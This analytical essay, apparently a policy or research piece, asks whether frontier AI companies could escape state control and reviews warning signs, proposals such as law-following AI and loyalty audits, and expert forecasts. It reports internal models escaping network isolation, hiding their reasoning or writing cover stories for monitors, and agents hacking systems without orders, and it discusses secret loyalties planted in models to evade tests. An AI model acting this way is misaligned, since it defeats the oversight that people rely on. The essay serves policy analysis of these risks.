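Counting the unreleased models also changes the apparent trend, but much less than the choice of method does. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's pace had hardly changed apart from one jump at Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

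In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a further gap on OpenAI's graph between GPT-6.2, its latest public model, and the next internal one. But perplexity captures only the initial training, and it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

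In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24, 2026), Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff wanted to stop training new models. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, which would make the gap between internal and public models permanent rather than temporary.

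The reason for withholding the models would be safety, since they had proved hard to control in tests, but outsiders would see the same thing if a company withheld a model to gain power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after an internal research model got past its network isolation. A government review timed for a model's release would have come too late to prevent that breach.

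### What officials knew about the withheld models

Officials knew a good deal about the models that companies planned to sell. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's technology council, says Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks was criticising Anthropic, so his wording may be unfair, but he confirms that the company told officials what the model could do. By May, the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

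In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which both sides considered about as capable as Mythos. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI disliked the arrangement but accepted it.

It is much harder to tell what officials knew about models that companies kept for themselves. The government finished its framework for voluntary testing by early August but has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies do not have to say whether they took part, and that outsiders cannot tell whether companies disclose new breakthroughs. Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. After the June ban, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models,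 so officials may have tested Model 2 during the summer, but the public cannot check whether they did.

The rules give officials little help in spotting these signs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies' legal obligations begin mainly when they release a system to outsiders. The voluntary American review has the same gap.

Even when a company cooperates, a warning sign can take months to become public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15.

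Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, but not from officials with security clearances.

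Members of Congress seem to have learned about the gap from the press. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said the American people should hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

In the most encouraging case, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced on December 2 that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also reports that experts have no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. A company that could secretly read other people's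 messages would have an enormous advantage over its government, so the companies' disclosure is reassuring. But officials learned of the discoveries because the companies chose to tell them. The agencies also assessed the danger together with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

Officials may not be able to do such work alone. The Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about three and a half hours. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*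 (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers until it had secured American systems. The centre's weakness may make the government look less capable than it is, because the National Security Agency has its own skilled staff and already uses Mythos.

### Nine signs and their latest readings

Besides the gap, a company's lead over its nearest competitor matters. Among released models, that lead was small in November. Zvi, in *AI #195*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch index and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. The table lists nine signs and their readings in early December 2026.

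| Sign | Mechanism it tracks | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and released models | Exclusive access | Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October | A company may withhold a model for safety |
| Lead over the second company | Sole control of superhuman AI | Almost none among released models, by Zvi's account | The comparison leaves out internal models |
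| Speed-up of a company's own research | Intelligence explosion | About double at Anthropic, according to METR | The estimate rests on the company's data and varies with the method |
| Reliance of defence on one supplier | A state that cannot switch the company off | The Pentagon could replace Claude for most work, but officials still wanted Mythos for cyber defence | Several contractors may all be using the same model |
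| Lawful orders defied without cost | De facto sovereignty | None known; Anthropic obeyed the June ban within hours | Officials may avoid giving orders that they expect the company to refuse |
| Company-owned power and chip supply | Independence from suppliers and the grid | Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | Police can enter a private power station, but not a rented data centre abroad |
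| Officials' ability to test models themselves | A state that acts too late | Weak at the Commerce Department, according to AP | Other agencies may be testing in secret |
| Disclosure of dangerous discoveries | Concealment from the state | Companies reported their findings on encryption | A company can report one discovery and hide another |
| Model rules that put company instructions above the law | AI that would help the company against the state | Unknown for unreleased models, which outsiders can test only on the companies' terms | A model may not follow its written rules |

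The last row covers the danger Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, that the police and army might rely on an AI loyal to a chief executive. This is a reason to read the rules a company publishes for its models, particularly those on what a model should do when the company's instructions conflict with a court order. But good published rules don't show that a company is safe, because one planning a coup would publish them too.

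### False alarms

An AI company's valuation and share price are weak evidence of whether the state can still control it. In ThePrint, Mukunda argues that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly. Even if he is right, a valuation reflects what investors hope for, and investors can be wrong. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on November 24, in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK. Judged by its share price, the company would have seemed to be getting weaker on the same day that Mills's article about its powerful unreleased models came out.

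An invitation to a summit shows only that politicians want to talk to a company. Mukunda worries that "the invitation could one day run the other way". It would be a bad sign if heads of government could not leave a company out of a summit, or had to accept its agenda to get its help.

A company does not escape its state's control by refusing a contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, or by paying for election advertisements that rivals answer with their own.

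The cyber attacks that AI agents carried out without orders are a different kind of warning, because they show that companies cannot fully control their own systems. That would be alarming even if the companies obeyed every law. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over 80 such incidents. As long as OpenAI defends itself in court and obeys the judgment, the lawsuit is evidence of the state's authority.

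### Which signs come early enough

A government has the most time to respond to signs that develop slowly. A ministry's dependence on one supplier grows over several years, which leaves time to keep a second supplier. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, and they need permits. The government can hire more people to test models at any time, and it needs them to interpret most of the other signs.

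The gap between a company's internal and public models can also be an early sign, but only if somebody measures how much better the internal model is. If a company withholds a model for four months at the recent pace of about 19 points a year on the Epoch index, its next model would be about six points better by then. If automated research raised progress to ten times the old pace of 14.5 points a year, the gain would be about 48 points, twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The delay is four months in both cases, so measuring the gap in months would miss the larger gain, and quarterly reports would be too slow.

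Open defiance comes too late to be a useful warning, because a company that successfully defies its state is already a de facto sovereign. An earlier sign would be officials' reluctance to enforce their own orders. In August, for example, the US Air Force suspended its order that contractors remove Anthropic's products. One exemption may be sensible, but a growing number for a single company would be a warning sign.

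### Why a secret loyalty might give no sign

A company that relied on its model's secret loyalty could look better on nearly every row of the table. It would not need to withhold the model, because the plan would work best if every ministry bought a copy. It could obey each order promptly, welcome inspectors and publish rules that put the law first. Officials might reward this behaviour by using the model more.

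Testing a model for a secret loyalty might not help, because the model would behave well until a crisis. Inspectors could also get false results if they used the model to check its own records. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a harmless cover story for the people monitoring them. Nobody claims that these models have a secret loyalty, but their behaviour suggests that reading a model's stated reasons would not reliably expose one.

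Investigators would be more likely to find evidence in the company's training records, or to get it from an employee who had helped give the model its loyalty or had seen someone else do it. Many people talked to Mills, which suggests that staff do speak up when they are worried. But they can report only what they see, and in Kastner's scenario an AI system passes the loyalty on to its successor without human help. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people still directed Anthropic's research in October 2026 but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. As that happens, fewer people will be able to notice and report a secret loyalty.

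## Proposals to keep companies under the law

Most researchers who have proposed remedies want rules in place before any company has a decisive lead, because warning signs are useful only if somebody can still act on them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would end exclusive access. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law above the company, so that a chief executive could not turn the AI against the state. A third party, she adds, would have to check compliance with both rules.

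### Selling every model the company uses

Under the first rule, a rival or a government agency could buy the same model the leading company's researchers use. In the earlier example of a three-month lead, a follower that used the leader's model to speed up eightfold would end 11 index points behind instead of 36.

The rule would need to limit the price, because a company could otherwise comply while charging more than anyone could pay. It would also have to cover the number and speed of copies, since the company's staff might use a million fast copies while customers waited for a few slow ones. Safety testing before each sale would add to the delay. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a month of testing would leave the company about 12 points ahead, or half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

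A more serious problem is that some models may be too dangerous to sell, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already fear. Cotra's rule would force a company to sell such a model or stop using it. The rule would work well if the company stopped using the model, but if the company sold it, criminals could buy it too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* avoids this choice by setting different access rules for each ability. The public should normally have access to AI that is skilled at strategy. AI that is skilled at cyber attack should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several parties should watch how they use it. Few people should have access to AI that designs weapons, but more than one government body should supervise them. Employees and auditors should share the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it to plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to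 find. This is safer than selling every ability to everyone, but it helps rivals less, because they would not get the research model that lets the leader extend its lead.

### An AI that refuses an illegal order

Cotra's second rule resembles a proposal that legal scholars have worked out in more detail. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so would benefit their employer on balance. The threat of prison deters human officials but not an AI, so its developer has to build in the refusal.

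In one example, set in 2032, a president who is losing her re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following system would refuse the order, just as a human soldier should.

The same kind of refusal could protect a state from a company. If a chief executive told the company's AI to break into the army's networks, a law-following AI would refuse because that is a crime. But some steps towards power are legal. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not be against the law, so developers would have to forbid it separately. A law-following AI could also have helped with most of the public steps in Kastner's scenario without breaking the law.

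O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an AI obeys the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injury to others. They do not expect it to obey every minor regulation, and would let it take some legal risks. They prefer the law to a company's own ethical code because elected legislatures make the law, whereas AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. They would require proof that an AI follows the law before anyone deploys it in the most dangerous uses. They also suggest technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large computing systems.

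But laws are often unclear. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president and call the other's orders illegal. An AI that obeyed only lawful orders could not determine whom to obey until a court decided. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, forbids the AI to do anything clearly illegal. If an action might be illegal, the AI asks a legal adviser about the likely consequences and weighs them against the benefit to the person it serves. This would work badly with powerful people, because a company that controlled the prosecutors would face no consequences, and its AI would go ahead with anything that was not clearly illegal.

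Existing laws also have gaps, because legislators wrote them for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of AI agents could learn to evade safeguards against financial market manipulation. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts already infer people's intentions from their circumstances, and could infer an AI's from its instructions and written reasoning.

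A captured legislature is a harder problem. If a company's allies passed a statute postponing elections, an AI that obeyed every statute would help enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the safeguards of the American system, in which several elected bodies must approve a law and independent judges can strike it down. The AI they propose would also follow the constitution, so it could refuse to enforce a statute that plainly violated it. But a company that could capture a legislature might also be able to choose the judges who interpret the constitution. Developers could avoid this by training models to obey the law as it stood on some earlier date, but those models would ignore legitimate reforms made after that date.

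Writing such a rule is also much easier than making a model follow it. In 2025, OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable laws, but the next year its agents broke into Hugging Face. 龙 reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all broken into or damaged computer systems, even when they "knew" they should not.

### Checks on the people who build the models

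A chief executive might secretly retrain a law-abiding model, so Cotra also wants controls inside the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests having different teams handle different stages of development and several people review all the code. After training, the company would make a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places, so that anyone could check later whether the model had changed. Anyone who wanted to use a version without safety limits would need permission from several people, and the company would log what they did with it.

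A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that somebody planted in a model during training. Auditors would therefore need access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code with its full history of changes. A separate team would try to plant a loyalty without the auditors detecting it.

The table shows which step each of Forethought's main recommendations would block.

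| Recommendation | Step it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Planting a loyalty in AI that the state will buy | The company may know more about hiding a loyalty than auditors know about finding one |
| Several suppliers for military AI | Gaining control of enough weapons at once | The suppliers may all have used one company's AI to design their systems |
| Shared access to advanced AI | Using superhuman AI that nobody else has | Each additional user is another person who could misuse or leak it |
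| Limits on executives' access | Retraining the model in secret, or using it without safety limits | Executives may be able to remove the limits |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that neither side can change a government contract alone and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Kastner's fictional chief executive partly fits that description, since he has the loyalty planted before he decides whether to use it. But his AI systems plant it, so rules that bind only human engineers would not have stopped him. The AI would have to refuse, and people would have to review the AI's work as well as one another's.

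Another proposal is legal protection for whistleblowers. According to 龙, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, which made some of their colleagues doubt the company's commitment to safety. The dismissals may have been justified, but employees who lack a protected way to report a danger cannot be sure which disclosures will lead to dismissal.

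### What companies and governments have adopted

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The developers that signed the voluntary White House accord later that month also agreed to admit evaluators. Evaluators inside a company can examine models it never intends to release, but they can only report what they find, and the company can end their access.

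OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not decided whether it should test models itself.

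The companies modeled their planned Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government commission oversees its work. The planned Authority has no such law or oversight behind it. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Authority's membership rules are undecided, and its first round of evaluations will probably not include Meta and many developers of open models.

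Customers could give the Authority some power by refusing to buy from companies that its auditors had not approved. A company with sole control of superhuman AI could ignore such a boycott, because its customers would have no other supplier.

Only legislation could bind a company that wanted to leave. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require at least two independent safety assessments a year, according to 龙. The bill would also let the Commerce Department halt a laboratory's training or use of AI that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A quiet takeover of the government might not meet either threshold, so the bill would need a separate test for it. The bill's prospects are also uncertain because the administration's Super Intelligence Force has ruled out proposing new legislation, according to Infobae.

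Australia has gone further than the US federal government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. On November 10 the government announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalize companies that refused independent checks. A government review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The announcement came without a draft law or a starting date, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The firm's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since recommended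 giving evaluators "employee-like access".

Britain has relied on cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help companies agree on good practice rather than impose requirements. American states can require audits by law, although Congress could override them.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What would happen if a company left |
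|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and other developers had promised them | The evaluators would lose their access and the company would have broken its word |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The founders hoped to launch it by early 2027 | Its founders had announced no penalty |
| Laws of American states | New York had passed an AI safety law | The company would still have to obey while it did business in the state |
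| Australian standards | The government had announced them but not yet legislated | The company could escape by giving up its business in Australia |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Members of Congress had received it | If Congress passed it, the Commerce Department could order the company to stop training |

### Where the proposals conflict

Several equally capable companies can check one another's systems, but each has less time for safety because the others may overtake it. People who fear a monopoly say governments could slow all the companies at once. Those who worry more about the race might accept a single state project. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar object that nobody outside such a project would understand its systems well enough to audit them. If a government created one anyway, they recommend letting several organisations sell access to its models and having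 the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project.

Wide access also lets criminals use downloadable models such as GLM-5.3 to attack software. Supporters of open access reply that defenders get the same tools, and that secrecy leaves the most powerful AI with a few executives and officials. Sharing the most powerful AI only with trusted users would reduce the risk of crime, but it would give power to whoever chose those users, as the White House did for GPT-5.6. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes including representatives of all political parties among the trusted users, which would make it harder for a president to reserve the best AI for his allies.

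Opponents of stronger state control include the companies that would be subject to it. According to 龙, Zuckerberg and Huang argue that rules like those in Anthropic's bill would burden new developers and let established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Both men have a commercial interest in making this argument, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules it can afford to follow. The power to halt training could also help a president punish a company he disliked, and in Judge Lin's view the government had already punished Anthropic in this spirit. Supporters reply that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

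*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes contracts that let either the company or the government veto a dangerous project. A veto would stop either side from acting alone, but would not help if the two agreed to seize power together. A law-following AI would refuse to help either one, if its training had worked and neither could replace it.

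## How likely specialists think it is

Each of these safeguards has drawbacks, so how far a government should go in adopting them depends partly on how likely the danger is. Researchers and forecasters have published probabilities for related outcomes. Some are for one person ruling the world, some for any unfair concentration of wealth and power, and many for the government taking over the company. None is for a company being able to defy its host state and prevail.

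### A chief executive as dictator

Members of the AI Futures Project team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, and the team calls these figures guesses. The figures are conditional on AI itself not taking over, so someone who gave AI takeover a 30 per cent chance would multiply them by 0.7, giving an overall chance of 1.4 to 14 per cent.

The team counts only scenarios in which one person effectively rules the world. This excludes a company that controls only the United States and a small group of executives ruling together. The team thinks the probability would be higher if it counted such groups.

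The most sceptical reply to the scenario came from the reader who thought a secret loyalty would multiply the chief executive's odds by ten at most, but he never said what the odds were without it. He later put the chance of success above 50 per cent for an AI with the political skill of the fictional Agent-5. He added that he knew people who doubted that AI would gain such skill in the first years of an intelligence explosion, or that the skill would be so useful. The sceptics and the AI Futures team therefore disagree more about whether anyone will have a secretly loyal superhuman AI than about what it could do.

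### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest recent survey is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

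The experts considered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that companies and governments take practical and cost-effective ones.

| Power centralization | Result |
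|---|---|
| Average severity without new measures, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 without new measures | 18 per cent |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with practical measures | 11 per cent |
| Share of all experts who named it among their three main concerns | 23.5 per cent |

It ranked fourth in severity, but just 0.02 points behind the three risks above it. Only AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks worried more of the experts.

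The estimate of an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years refers to a much broader outcome than the AI Futures estimate does. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The group could be a government, a dozen companies or a class of investors. They also discuss how power might become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Workers, consumers and voters could gradually lose influence as strikes become ineffective and the cooperation of consumers and voters matters less.

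The threshold for catastrophe is also low compared with a takeover. It would be met by more than a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy, or a financial loss above $100 billion. A company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion could cause a loss of that size by overcharging its customers by a third for five years, while obeying every order its government gave it. An expert could therefore assign a high probability to catastrophic centralization and still think it impossible for a company to gain the power of a state.

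The survey has other weaknesses as a forecast, most of which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate prediction, some had volunteered, and people who study a danger tend to rate it as more likely than good general forecasters do. The range of 12 to 25 per cent around the 18 per cent figure is the uncertainty in the group's average, so individual experts differed by much more. They disagreed particularly about power centralization, because there is no historical rate to start from.

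For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For power centralization, these organisations are also the most likely to end up with the power. One participant made this point about the developers, who are often best placed to capture the benefits of AI.

### AI companies after AGI

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, will_aldred (2024) asked a question closer to the claim at issue, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* As of November 9, 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6 per cent. Early that year, 55 forecasters had put it at 10 per cent, with a range from 5 to 26. On the same November day, forecasters also gave a 6 per cent chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. When 32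 people had answered that second question in October 2024, the median was 7 per cent but the mean was 14, so a few of them must have thought it much more likely than the rest did.

These questions come from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024), which assumes AGI has not caused human extinction. Like the AI Futures estimate, the answers therefore exclude some of the worst futures. They also exclude any takeover more than five years after AGI.

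A company can have military power without being sovereign. The English East India Company had a large army and remained subject to Parliament, and an AI company might likewise run a fleet of drones under government contract. A company could also rule through a captured president without having any forces of its own. The 6 per cent could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of corporate sovereignty. It is still some evidence that forecasters consider the military scenarios unlikely but not absurd.

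Forecasters seem more doubtful about the economic scenarios. On October 26, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.4 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but at that rate the world economy would still take nearly ten years to double. A company trying to outgrow its host state needs capital that doubles about every month.

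### Government control of an AI company

Forecasters have paid more attention to the possibility that the US government takes control first. The Metaculus question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) also covers government control of any AI project. Another Metaculus question, *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), covers a weaker form of control over frontier models. Kalshi traders bet real money on a similar event, and PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* and Octagon AI recorded the prices.

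Manifold's traders use play money. Its markets include *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*. The last two had very few traders, so one person could easily have moved the price.

| What the US government would do | Deadline | Platform | Probability, with date |
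|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | Metaculus | 20% (autumn 2025); 23% (June 4, 2026) |
| Take operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | Kalshi | 37% (March 18, 2026); 40% (June 7, 2026) |
| Take control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | Manifold | 37% (November 30, 2024); 30% (April 13, 2025); 21% (February 1, 2026) |
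| Take ownership or control of a major AI laboratory | Before 2029 | Manifold | 23% (September 2025) |
| Take functional control of Anthropic | By the end of 2027 | Manifold | 14% (April 2026) |
| Gain a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI | Before 2028 | Metaculus | 10% (August 2025) |

All these values are older than the order of June 12, 2026 that took Fable 5 offline, and nobody should read them as current.

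In early June, Kalshi's traders put the probability at 40 per cent, while forecasters on Metaculus put it at 23. Kalshi's question covers one more year, which would raise the Metaculus figure to about 30 per cent if the yearly risk stayed constant. Differences in the wording or the forecasters must account for the other ten points. Kalshi's price also jumped by nine points on a single day in April. Manifold's traders, by contrast, came to think control of OpenAI less likely than they had in the months after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, perhaps because nothing of the kind had happened yet.

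Estimates depend heavily on what counts as control. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* put the chance for at least one frontier company at 75 per cent for soft nationalization and 40 per cent for hard. Only two people had answered, so the numbers are worthless as forecasts, but their answer was nearly twice as high under the softer definition. A related market, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, defines soft nationalization rather broadly. Permanent government liaisons inside OpenAI, together with a federal licensing requirement, could be enough. Hard nationalization involves things like government ownership of all the company's research.

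*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a report from the Washington policy institute IAPS, describes a workshop on who will build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster. Assuming that somebody in the United States builds such an AI by 2035, participants gave a 34 per cent chance that it will come from a project led by the US government. Subject experts averaged 40 per cent and forecasters 28. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium led by the government, at 14 per cent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 and a government laboratory at 4. They gave nationalizing a company 4 per cent and legally compelling one 3. Most of the 34 per cent is therefore for arrangements that companies might join willingly, in which their engineers could keep a good deal of influence.

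The October forecasts on Metaculus are similar. The median date for an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes was February 2028, within Aschenbrenner's range. But forecasters gave only an 11 per cent chance that the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a government project, and an 87 per cent chance that it will be part of a for-profit corporation. Different people answered each question, so the answers may not be fully consistent, but a large public project that pays companies to do the work would fit all of them.

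The company scenarios could still happen under government control as these markets define it, so the probability of government control does not give the probability that those scenarios fail. In Kastner's story, the chief executive wins despite an oversight committee that most of these markets would probably count as control.

### How a chain of conditions behaves

A reader can also break a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Kastner's scenario needs at least five:

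1. One company gains a commanding lead.
2. Its AI acquires the goals that the chief executive intends.
3. Nobody outside the plot can discover those goals.
4. The chief executive decides to take power.
5. The government fails to stop him in time.

If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the five probabilities.

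| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Small differences in the probability given to each step lead to large differences in the overall estimate. The AI Futures team's lowest estimate, 2 per cent, corresponds to about 46 per cent for each step, and its highest, 20 per cent, to about 72 per cent. Two people who agree on nearly all the facts could differ by that much.

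Estimating each step separately and then multiplying would be wrong because the steps affect one another. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company gains a commanding lead, and a 50 per cent chance that the government fails to act. If the two were unrelated, both would happen 25 per cent of the time. But a company with such a lead would have more money to spend on politics, and the army would find it harder to do without the company's AI. If the government's chance of failing to act is 80 per cent when a company has that lead, both happen 40 per cent of the time.

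Other steps make each other less likely. Developers who know how to give an AI the right goals may also know how to check them, so success at the second step, alignment, could make the third, secrecy, less likely. If each had a 50 per cent chance overall, but secrecy had only a 20 per cent chance once alignment had worked, both would occur 10 per cent of the time, not 25. The AI Futures Project mentions another such link. If developers can solve alignment only during a government-coordinated slowdown, officials will probably be watching the companies closely by then, and a chief executive will have fewer chances to plot.

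People also tend to judge a detailed story as more likely than it is, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In Kastner's scenario, the ally's election victory and the chief executive's appointment as adviser make the takeover easier to imagine, but the two together cannot be more likely than the victory alone. It is also a mistake to dismiss the whole danger because one detail seems far-fetched, since the chief executive might take power even if that part did not happen.

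An AI company could gain the power of a state in several ways, so the outcome is more likely than any one scenario. Kastner considered his scenario one of a few that were about equally likely. The AI Futures Project also describes a scenario in which a chief executive writes his own authority into the model's rules, and employees notice but feel unable to object. In another, a small group keeps the best AI or the computing power for itself. If three unrelated scenarios each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9 per cent.

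Real routes share some steps, which lowers the total somewhat. If three five-step routes shared their first three steps, and every step had a 50 per cent chance, the total would be about 7 per cent. A safeguard against one of the shared steps would then reduce the total more than a safeguard against a single route. Halving the chance that any company gets a commanding lead would halve the chance of every route that needs one, whereas a perfect test for secret loyalties would not stop a chief executive who had no need to hide his loyalties.
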